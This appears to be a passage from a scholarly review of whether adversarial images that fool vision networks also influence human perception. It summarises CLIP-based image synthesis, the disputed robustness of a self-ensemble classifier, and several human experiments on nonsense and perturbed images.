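Combining a small ensemble with a carefully chosen prior produces far more detailed pictures. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses three versions of CLIP, a network that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and is trained to make the lists similar when the text is the image's caption. The target is a description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and the score is the cosine similarity between its list and the image's.

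The method builds the image as a sum of components at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ))

Each Pᵣ is a picture of r by r pixels, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and "resize" enlarges it to full size. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

1. Enlarge all the components and add them up.
2. Make 32 copies of the result. Shift each by a random amount, up to 56 pixels in any direction, and add random noise.
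3. Compute the gradient of the score for the copies on the three networks, and combine the results.
4. Adjust all the components at once, and repeat for 100 steps.

The sum over resolutions helps because each value in a coarse component adds up the gradients of many pixels. In the 8 by 8 component, each value covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. With the simplest kind of enlargement, the gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients for its 784 pixels. If making every pixel in the block brighter would raise the score equally, the sum is 784 times the gradient of one pixel, and the coarse component changes the block 784 times as much in one step as the full-resolution component does. If the useful changes alternate between brighter and darker, they cancel in the sum, and only fine components change. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than fine noise, although the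 noise can still appear.

The same averaging argument applies here, with neighbouring pixels in place of networks. The shifted copies extend it to positions, as the jitter described earlier does. With 32 copies and three networks, each step combines 96 gradients. But if a feature is specific to one network and works at any position, only averaging across the three networks can remove it, because shifting the image has no effect on it.

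Fort and Whitaker use three pictures to show what the ingredients contribute. Optimising the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding shifts, noise and the ensemble gave some structure, but the picture was still incoherent. Adding the sum over resolutions made it natural and easy to interpret. The second picture doesn't separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the shifts and noise, but Fort and Whitaker report that the ensemble improves the results only "marginally" and that a single network is sufficient, so most of the improvement comes from the prior. The ensemble's small effect is roughly what the averaging argument predicts, since averaging over three networks shrinks the private parts only from 10 to 5.8 in the earlier example.

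An earlier series of pictures in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) supports this. The researchers optimised an image to match a description of the University of Cambridge, adding parts of their method one at a time. Optimising a full-resolution image alone produced noise. Adding random pixel noise during the optimisation produced a hint of structure, adding random shifts produced the shapes of buildings, and adding the full set of resolutions produced a clear picture. The evidence is limited to one target and the researchers' own description of the results.

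*Direct Ascent Synthesis* contains no experiment with people. Even if people recognised every picture, the result would be hard to interpret, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, including which things in an image they consider worth mentioning. A recognisable volcano may reflect that training rather than a similarity that arises when a network learns from images alone. CLIP also tends to give higher scores to images that spell out the target. Fort and Whitaker suppress this by giving the text "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the score. Without such a correction, a person might name a picture by reading it, which would show nothing about how CLIP or people represent volcanoes.

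In another experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan avoided captions by optimising images on seven ImageNet classifiers with the same kind of prior. They judged that the images looked like their targets. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two general-purpose AI models, correctly identified the object in all eight images, but again no one tested people systematically.

Recognition by another AI model is a poor substitute for testing people. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the prior to a single model, Gemma 3, which takes both images and text as input. They optimised each image until its activity at a chosen layer resembled the model's activity for a word such as "Jupiter". GPT-5 recognised about half of the animal images made using the first layer when it was told to expect an animal. Some images for other concepts contained written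 words instead of the object. Wybitul and colleagues report that many of the images GPT-5 recognised would not be easy for people to recognise, and they treat recognition by people as a stronger requirement than transfer to another model.

### An ensemble inside one classifier

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built a classifier that uses both the multiple resolutions and the ensemble. They adapted ResNet152, a network trained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels. Each version has its own random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.

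The ensemble consists of the network's own layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer, and found that a perturbation which changes the final label usually leaves the earlier layers unaffected. A picture of a dog that the last layer labels "car" still has dog-like activity in the middle of the network. Their method therefore combines the layers' answers. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers, so that an extreme score from one or two layers can't decide the answer.

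To find images this classifier assigns strongly to a label, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from plain grey and followed the gradient towards that label for 400 steps, this time with no prior on the image. The results looked like apples or girls, for example. The same procedure gave noise on an ordinary ResNet152, and suggestive patterns but no recognisable pictures on a leading robust network. They show four images for every one of the 100 classes, so the recognisable ones are not a lucky selection. When they started from photographs and allowed large changes, the procedure turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and turned a cloud into the snow on a mountain.

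Researchers call gradients like these perceptually aligned, because following them makes an image look to people more like the target class. Robust networks often have them, for reasons that a later section explains. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that the reverse also holds, so a network whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will be robust. Their own measurements seemed to support this. The strongest version they built without adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, meaning that it still labelled that share of test images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

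Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, found that these figures were much too high. They trained the publicly released version of the classifier and confirmed that the standard test gave robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. But the classifier's random changes to its input and its rule for combining layers made the gradients misleading, so the test missed many perturbations that would have fooled the classifier. A stronger test that allowed for both cut robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The gradients were still perceptually aligned, and Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable gradients with low robustness.

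The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to an image. The apple pictures show the result of following one path, which starts from grey and may go a long way. Robust accuracy depends on all the small changes an attacker could make to each test picture. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, enough for both a recognisable path towards "apple" and many tiny changes that reach the same label without looking like anything. Human-looking gradients therefore do not prove that a classifier is human-like. Robustness wouldn't prove it either, since Reznik and colleagues found that even robust classifiers predicted people's choices less accurately than the majority answers of other people did.

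The figures of 11% and 14% come from a corrected version of the rebuttal, published in 2025. The first version reported a robust accuracy near zero, but a bug had let the perturbations grow far beyond the budget. Fort (2025) documented the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it. For a stronger version of the classifier than the released one, Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is still less than half of the original 48%.

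Fort's other objection is that robust accuracy may count some human-like answers as mistakes. The measure assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what people see. At a lecture in 2024, he showed the audience two pictures he had perturbed within this limit and a limited set of labels. Most of the audience called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, as the classifier did. CIFAR pictures are tiny and often ambiguous, so a small change could plausibly change people's answers too. But Fort reports no count of the answers and no comparison with the unaltered pictures, and two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. Only some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues examined resembled the new class.

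## Can people guess how machines label nonsense images?

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that their evolutionary algorithm could produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they collected no data from people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people in a series of experiments. When participants had to choose among 48 labels for each image, about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same answers and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how many participants beat chance and the second measures how often the average participant agreed with the network, but the two teams disagree about what the figures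 imply.

### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answer for each image. All the experiments were online, and at least 200 people signed up for each.

Four of the eight experiments used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". In the easiest version, participants chose between AlexNet's label for an image and a label picked at random from those of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more than half the time.

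Someone who prefers "bagel" to a random label such as "pinwheel" for a golden blob may be going by colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Most participants (91%) still favoured the network's first choice more often than not, although the share of images on which people tended to agree with the network fell from 94% to 71%. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images, beyond superficial ones such as colour.

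When they then showed all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants scored above chance, and the network's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% for random answers. When the researchers asked only "What is this?", without mentioning a machine, 90% of participants scored above chance. People may therefore have been naming what they saw in both versions, rather than reasoning about a machine.

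Four more experiments used other kinds of image. In one, participants saw eight images resembling television static and picked the one that best matched a category label and five photographs of that category. The other three used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an altered surface texture. Between 81% and 89% of participants scored above chance.

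Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts machine labels better than researchers had assumed, and that people and networks use similar features, at least to some degree. They did not claim that people recognise the images spontaneously. A golden blob can look more like a bagel than a baseball without anyone taking it for a bagel, just as a cloud can look like a dog.

### Performance and competence

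A network trained on ImageNet must give every image one of 1,000 labels, so it can't label an image "black and white squiggles" or "a bit like a crossword puzzle, but not one". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that such limits can make two systems look more different than they are.

His distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, while performance is what it does, which also depends on practical limits. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control hides what they know. Sometimes a difference in performance remains after researchers remove the limit. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so one team taught sign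 language to a chimpanzee called Nim, but he still failed to learn its grammar.

Firestone recommends matching or allowing for such limits before drawing conclusions, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* later cited this advice when discussing how to test AI systems. Restricting people to a list of labels follows the advice because it gives them a limit that the network already has.

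The same principle shows a weakness in the experiments, however. AlexNet's label scores higher than 999 others, including any that fit the picture almost as well. A participant given two labels has to reject only one, and even the version with 48 labels leaves out most of the alternatives.

### How two matches in 48 counted as agreement

Someone who picks labels at random in the 48-label task has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the network on each image, so the expected total over 48 images is one match. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who did better than this as agreeing with the network, which means that two matches were enough. They also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. The probability that a random guesser gets k matches is

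P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images match.

| Matches out of 48 | Share of random guessers | Share of these counted as agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | none |
| 1 | 37.2% | half |
| 2 | 18.6% | all |
| 3 | 6.1% | all |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | all |

The contributions in the last column add up to about 45%. Dujmović and colleagues point out that a group of blindfolded participants would show 45% agreement by this measure. The real participants reached 88% and 90%, so they clearly saw something in the images that helped them.

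The measure does not show how often participants matched the network. If every participant matched it on two images and disagreed on the other 46, the result would still be 100%. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on at least half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues therefore computed the mean share of images on which a participant and the network agreed.

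| Images and task | Options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's second choice as wrong label | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
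| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an altered texture | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

To compare the means, suppose a participant sees the network's label in a share s of the images and picks at random for the rest. With n options, the expected agreement is s + (1 − s)/n. The 74.2% in the first row corresponds to s = 48%, the 61.6% in the second to 23%, and the 10.1% in the third to 8%. For the altered digits, s is about 5%, although 89% of participants counted as above chance.

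Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments with the replies by Dujmović and colleagues. He defended the original measure, a count of participants, with an analogy. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, it is wrong to say that the diet is totally ineffective, however little each person loses. An average could also mislead, because a few people might lose a great deal while most gain a little. Counting participants is a reasonable way to test whether the images are totally unrecognisable, but mean agreement better shows how similarly people and networks label them.

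*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post from the month after the original paper, used the same data but counted only the participants whose scores were too high to put down to luck. The share of participants counted fell from 98% to 81.2% when the wrong labels were random, from 91% to 31.3% when the wrong label was the network's second choice, and from 88% to 47.4% when there were 48 labels.

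These drops are less damaging than they look, because the chance level falls too. With 48 labels, the stricter rule requires four matches, which fewer than 2% of random guessers would achieve, far below the observed 47.4%. Firestone raised this objection to a similar comparison in the draft he reviewed, and Dujmović and colleagues removed that comparison. The result under the stricter rule also depends heavily on the number of answers. For the static-like images it is only 8.4%, but each participant answered only eight times. Under the rule used there, even four matches were not enough, although random guessing would produce only one on average.

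### Educated guesses

An average of 10% could mean that people faintly recognise most of the images or easily recognise a few. Dujmović and colleagues found large differences between images. The image the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. The "computer keyboard" image contains repeated rectangles, which fit a keyboard but also other things. On 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. For about three-quarters of the images, people most often chose a label other than the network's, which ranked ninth or tenth on average.

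This ranking matters for Zhou and Firestone's argument about confidence. A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities and exaggerates the gaps between them. A label that scores 5 points higher than another gets a probability e⁵, or about 148, times as high. Zhou and Firestone suggest treating participants' answers as votes and applying a similar step, which could make people as a group look as confident as the network. This works for the static-like images, because people's most common choice matched the network's in 75% of cases. For most of the patterned images in the 48-label task, it would make people confident of a different label. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), an earlier report by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, individual participants were not very confident in their answers, averaging far below the network's 99.6%.

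Dujmović and colleagues propose that participants made educated guesses, using visible features such as colour or curvature to rule out some labels and then choosing among the rest. This would produce roughly the averages observed. Someone who narrowed 48 labels down to ten and then guessed would be right 10% of the time. With two labels, someone who ruled out the wrong one for half of the images and guessed on the rest would score 75%, close to the 74% that Zhou and Firestone found.

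To test this explanation, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 images and gave each one the network's label and three wrong labels. One group of 100 people saw wrong labels chosen at random, while another 100 saw wrong labels chosen because they shared a visible feature with the image. For the second group, a glowing orange curve that the network labels "volcano" also came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

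People agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong options were random labels, which replicates Zhou and Firestone's result with new participants. They would score almost exactly the same by ruling out two wrong labels and guessing between the other two. When the wrong options were competing labels, agreement fell to 28.5%, significantly above chance but only by 3.5 percentage points. The network gave its own label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

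Firestone objected that this design is nearly circular, because labels that seem to the researchers to fit an image will probably seem to the participants to fit it too. He also noted that his own study had already shown lower agreement when the wrong label was the network's second choice. Dujmović and colleagues accept the danger of circularity and don't claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. But they consider the network's second choice a poor test of whether people were guessing. When a network gives its first choice more than 99% confidence, the order of the remaining labels need not reflect which of them people would find tempting. Their result does show that people can usually match the visible features of these ten images to several categories, while the network assigns only one.

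### Other images with the same label

If a network and people represented "tile roof" in the same way, every image that the network confidently gives this label should look at least slightly like a tile roof. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues used images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, five for each category. For each of ten categories, they asked 100 people which of the five images looked most like the category and which looked least like it. They then showed new participants either the best or the worst images, each with the network's label and three random labels.

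People's agreement with the network's labels was well above the 25% chance level for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was over 99% confident about both. For "tile roof", replacing one image with another cut agreement from 75% to about 17%. Agreement below chance means people found random labels more fitting than the network's.

Firestone replied that you can't learn about a typical image by choosing the extremes, and that he and Zhou had expected the algorithm to produce a mixture. He is right that the experiment can't be used to estimate average agreement. But it does show that agreement on one image is weak evidence of a shared category, because the machine can give the same label, with the same confidence, to another image that looks like something else.

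### Images that people cannot read at all

Agreement also depends on which network and which method produced the image. Dujmović and colleagues compared images evolved for ImageNet with images evolved for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Participants chose from ten labels each time, so chance agreement was 10%. Mean agreement was about 26% for the ImageNet images, 13.5% for patterned digit images and 10.4% for static-like ones. Of the two digit results, only the 13.5% was significantly different from chance. But participants favoured "0" and "1" whatever the image, and after correcting for this bias, agreement was no better than chance on 16 of the 20 digit images.

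Similarly, participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with altered digits mostly answered "8", whatever digit the network had reported, according to the *Adversarial (re)Analysis*. That 89% of participants scored above chance is therefore particularly weak evidence that people could see the digits the network reported.

Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images for ImageNet categories. They started from random pixels and adjusted them along the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier, was over 99% confident of the target category. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time and picked the one that matched five photographs of a category. They agreed with both networks at chance level, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

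Yet people had scored 29% on Zhou and Firestone's static-like images, where chance was 12.5%. Those images were evolved rather than made using the gradient, and many contain a small object-like patch near the centre. Participants also saw the same eight images on every trial, so they could rule out the ones they had already used. Their accuracy rose from about 25% on the first trial to about 35% on the last. Ruling images out can't explain the whole result, though, because people already scored about twice the chance level on the first trial, when they had nothing to rule out. People can therefore see something in some kinds of static but not in others.

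Firestone calls the experiment with gradient-made static the most interesting part of the critique and accepts that people's guesses matched the network's labels only at chance level. He attributes this to acuity, because the eye may not resolve patterns at the scale of single pixels, even if the rest of the visual system could use them. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also make strange errors when an object changes only in colour or pose, and people can easily see those changes. Those errors show that acuity doesn't explain every difference between people and networks, but it may still explain the result with static.

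The journal's reviewers asked how well ResNet-18 could label the images made for AlexNet, because the result would mean less if other networks did no better than people. Dujmović and colleagues responded with an experiment on images that many networks label the same way.

### Images on which ten networks agree

Zhou and Firestone proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture about adversarial images whose computed pattern is visible and which fool several networks, even after changes such as rotation. If the networks also recognise ordinary images as well as people do, the conjecture predicts that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target. The use of ensembles in the previous section rests on a similar hope, that people also use the features many networks share.

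From 10,000 evolved images, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine of ten ImageNet classifiers confidently gave the same label. They left out images that plainly looked like their category. One group of participants chose between the classifiers' label and three wrong ones drawn at random from the labels of the other 19 images. For another group, the researchers first asked 20 people what each image looked like and used their answers to choose competing ImageNet labels.

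People agreed with the networks well above the 25% chance level when the other labels were random, and slightly but significantly below it when they were competing labels. Results were similar for images that had not been selected for agreement between networks. Two randomly chosen networks gave the new, selected images the same label more than 90% of the time, but this did not make people more likely to choose that label. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

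The researchers removed the most recognisable images before they began, which biases the result in one direction. The competing labels were also based on names that people had suggested, so some agreement between participants was to be expected. Still, this is fairer than relying on the researchers' judgement, and closer to asking participants to name the images freely. The above-chance score with random labels is consistent with the conjecture, which requires only some resemblance and not that people prefer the network's label to every other. But the experiment does not support the idea that agreement between networks makes their labels more meaningful to people. All ten networks had learned from ImageNet, so they could agree because of features in those photographs that people ignore.

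### Which conclusion survives?

In his review, Firestone insisted that he and Zhou meant to refute only the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and he quoted a letter from Nguyen conceding that it might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's team had claimed only that such images are possible, and had noticed that some become recognisable once people know the label. They also point out that Zhou and Firestone wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of features deeper than colour. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone makes the more modest claim that people chose the network's label more often than expected by chance.

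People can guess machine labels for nonsense images better than chance. All eight of the original experiments found this on average, and new participants produced the same result. This fits shared sensitivity, the weakest of the three claims set out at the start. The stronger conclusion about deeper features rests mainly on the experiment with the network's second choice, where mean agreement was 62%. That is above chance, but a small difference in colour or texture between "bagel" and "pretzel" could be enough to produce it.

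Colour and texture are visual features too, and a network may well use them. The blue and orange of the "starfish" image could lead both AlexNet and a person to the same label. But matching answers don't prove that both used the same feature. A person might choose "volcano" because of the orange curve while the network responds to fine detail elsewhere. Recolouring the curve would test this. If both relied on its colour, both should become less likely to answer "volcano". Neither team altered the images in this way.

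## Do small adversarial changes sway people too?

Unlike a nonsense image, a photograph of a cat with an adversarial perturbation contains a real object that competes with the network's label, and people still see the cat. If the perturbation also means something to them, an ordinary naming test will miss it, because they will answer "cat" every time. Researchers have tried to get round this by showing the picture so briefly that people are unsure what they saw, or by showing two versions of the same photograph, so that the object gives people no reason to choose one over the other.

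### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tried brief displays with three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph until an ensemble of ten ImageNet networks gave it the other label of its pair. The algorithm repeats a small version of the sign step described earlier:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ log P(target | x)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

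Here x₀ is the original photograph, the step size α is 2 and the budget ε is 32, both on the 0–255 scale. The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original. P comes from the geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities, so it drops sharply if even one network assigns the target a very low probability. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. People can see a change of this size on a screen, but with unlimited time they generally still name the right object.

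The researchers also put a simple model of the retina in front of each network. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the model blurs the image more towards its edges, by amounts based on measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. Detail that the eye couldn't resolve then contributes nothing to the gradient. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal model was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues later did not detect a reliably strong benefit from it.

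Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. Participants responded by pressing one of two buttons. At this speed people make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate. The short display also limits feedback between brain areas, a process the ten networks lack.

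A perturbation might cause mistakes merely by making the picture worse, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture, but its parts no longer line up with the object. The original perturbations fooled two networks outside the ensemble on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the categories, while the flipped ones fooled them on no more than about 1.5%.

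People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues report a difference in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Their Experiment 1 presents the same data again, so it is not a replication of the brief-display result. Some participants saw more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 sets of answers, and accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in 61 of them.

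Flipping the perturbation does not control for the detail it hides. A perturbation that lines up with the photograph may cover a dog's muzzle, while the flipped version covers the grass. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, about 50 other people made errors on 13.5% of images with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain part of the effect.

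Another condition in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain this way. They showed pictures from neither category, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40, and participants still had to answer "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, although hiding part of an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to prefer "dog". The preference was significant in their faster answers but not in the slowest third.

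### Two versions of one photograph

The perturbations that first surprised researchers were much smaller, and people could look at them for as long as they liked. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore reduced the maximum perturbation to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and removed the time limit. Online participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a named category.

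An ensemble of six networks supplied the gradients. ImageNet has labels for 120 dog breeds but none for "dog", so the researchers combined the networks' scores Sᵢ for the separate labels:

S(dog) = log Σ exp(Sᵢ) over dog breeds − log Σ exp(Sⱼ) over all other labels

Raising this score makes the image more doglike to the networks without specifying a breed. The researchers also rotated, resized and shifted the image at random during optimisation, so that the perturbation would still work on different screens and from different distances.

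Three experiments used different pairs of images. The last column of the table gives the percentage of people's choices that matched the networks' predictions, minus 50, as a 95% confidence interval across all four budgets.

| Experiment | Example of the two versions | Question | People | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photo pushed towards "cat", and the same photo pushed away from "cat" | Which is more catlike? | 389 | 3 to 5 |
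| 3 | An omelette photo pushed towards "cat", and the same photo with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more catlike? | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | An omelette photo pushed towards "cat", and the same photo pushed towards "truck" | Which is more catlike? In other blocks of trials: which is more trucklike? | 389 | 5 to 7 |

In Experiment 2, a perturbation could make a cat look more catlike simply by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same strength and texture. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, the unmirrored versions looked more distorted, so participants might have been choosing the more damaged picture. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in a further experiment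 and found that distortion did not explain the choices.

Experiment 4 controls for sharpness, distortion and hidden detail together. A participant who always picks the more distorted version will pick the same picture whether she is asked which is more catlike or which is more trucklike. Her choice will match the networks' on one question but not the other, so she will average 50%. A score above 50% requires choices that change with the question. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is odd, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

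The bias appeared for all four categories or pairs of categories in each of the three experiments, and it grew with the perturbation budget. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual images produced the result in Experiment 4, or that conspicuous perturbations swayed people more than faint ones. However, participants learned from the instructions that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have affected the results by encouraging some of them to look for computer-generated traces. They would still have had to see which traces suggested a cat and which suggested a truck to score above chance in Experiment 4.

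### How large is the influence?

With a perturbation budget of 2, participants in Experiment 4 chose the version that the networks predicted on 52% of trials, where chance was 50%. A network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. In the main condition of the 2018 experiment, the researchers kept only images that changed the ensemble's answer. Networks outside the ensemble are therefore a fairer comparison with people, and their answers also changed on most images.

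Such a small bias is detectable only because so many people took part. Each participant judged 96 pairs, not counting attention checks. If the researchers divided these evenly between the four budgets, each person judged 24 pairs at the smallest one. A bias of 2 percentage points adds about half a choice to the 12 expected by chance, but one person's total typically varies by about 2.4 through luck alone. Averaged across 389 people, the variation due to luck is only about half a percentage point, well below the 2-point bias.

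Inattention can't account for much of the gap between people and networks. Even if participants had answered half of the trials without looking, an overall agreement rate of 52% would mean they agreed with the networks on only 54% of the rest. Veerabadran and colleagues also consider inattention a minor factor and suggest several deeper differences. Networks learn from static pictures that are much less varied than everyday visual experience, usually learn only to classify, have at best an implicit representation of three-dimensional structure, and mostly lack feedback connections.

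The networks were also poor at predicting which images would sway people most. For each image, Veerabadran and colleagues compared the size of the bias in people with its size in a network outside the ensemble. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. All three were reliably above zero but low, so a perturbation with a strong effect on the network often had little effect on people.

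*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes the findings for a general audience. The influence is real, but it is only a slight preference between two versions of a picture. Both research papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a photograph, such as a politician's, to change how trustworthy the person seems, but neither tested this. The experiments used visible categories such as cats and bottles, and a newspaper reader would normally see only one version of a photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues think the risk deserves study because a tiny effect could add up over millions of viewers.

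People can also be more sensitive than networks to changes in an image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual definition by considering large perturbations that leave a network's label unchanged.

### Why a comparison can reveal what naming hides

Participants who classified one altered image at a time made few errors, even with a budget of 16. A simple model of choice shows that this is compatible with the bias in the paired experiments.

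Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a person, on average, 5 units more evidence for "omelette" than for "cat". The evidence varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A perturbation then moves the average 0.07 units towards "cat".

- In a naming task, the person answers "cat" only if the evidence falls below zero. The perturbation raises the chance of this from about 2.9 in ten million to 4.1 in ten million. No experiment could detect the difference.
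- In a comparison, the person picks whichever version gives more evidence for "cat". Both versions contain the same omelette, so its 5 units cancel out. Only the 0.07 units and the random variation remain, and the person picks the altered version 52% of the time.

The perturbation's effect is therefore measurable in only one of the two tasks. The comparison removes the signal that normally decides people's answers, so it can detect shared sensitivity, the weakest of the three claims set out at the start. For the same reason, it can't show that the omelette ever looked like a cat. It also doesn't test whether people and networks have the same category boundaries, because the altered photograph crosses the network's boundary but stays far from the person's.

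Perturbations made on robust networks, which the next section covers, can go further and change what people report seeing.

### Shape, architecture and image statistics

Veerabadran and colleagues compared two types of network to find out which makes perturbations that people respond to. Convolutional networks, which were inspired by the visual cortex, apply small filters across the image and build up larger patterns layer by layer. Self-attention networks divide the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start, which is less like the brain. The researchers trained both on the same data, and the two reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 86.3% and 86.6%.

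In a new version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, both pushed towards the same category with a budget of 16, one by a convolutional network and the other by a self-attention network. People chose the self-attention version as the better example of the category 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

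Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this preference to shape. They tested both types of network on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The self-attention networks relied on shape somewhat more often, 46.9% against 41.7%. Their perturbations also contained more edges, often along the contours of the object in the photograph. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

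Reliance on shape is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not vary it separately from architecture. Experiment 5 also lacked Experiment 4's second question, so it can't rule out that participants chose the self-attention versions because they preferred crisper edges, whatever the category. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but these checks don't measure edges. The new version of Experiment 4 does control for such a preference, and there the self-attention networks' advantage was only one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

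The similarity between the two architectures matters more for the wider question. If people responded only to images made on networks built like the visual cortex, the brain-like structure might explain the effect. Since images made on both types of network influenced people, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the main cause lies in the images. Natural photographs contain regularities that involve many pixels at once, such as the way short edges join into a contour or hairs lie together in fur. Any system that learns to recognise objects, brain or network, may become sensitive to these higher-order statistics.

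The mirrored control fits this account. Mirroring keeps the perturbation's texture but destroys its relation to the edges and surfaces of the photograph, and people preferred the unmirrored version. Still, the researchers reached their explanation largely by ruling out architecture. They did not test which regularities people and networks share by adding or removing a particular higher-order statistic and measuring whether both responded.

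### Could one person have adversarial images of their own?

All these perturbations were optimised on networks, so they could affect people only through features that networks and people have in common. A perturbation optimised on a particular person's visual system might be much stronger. Kriegeskorte (2015) suggests that images altered in this way may exist but remain undiscovered, because making them would require full access to a brain, which no one has. An image that fooled one person might exploit quirks of that person's brain and have no effect on anyone else.

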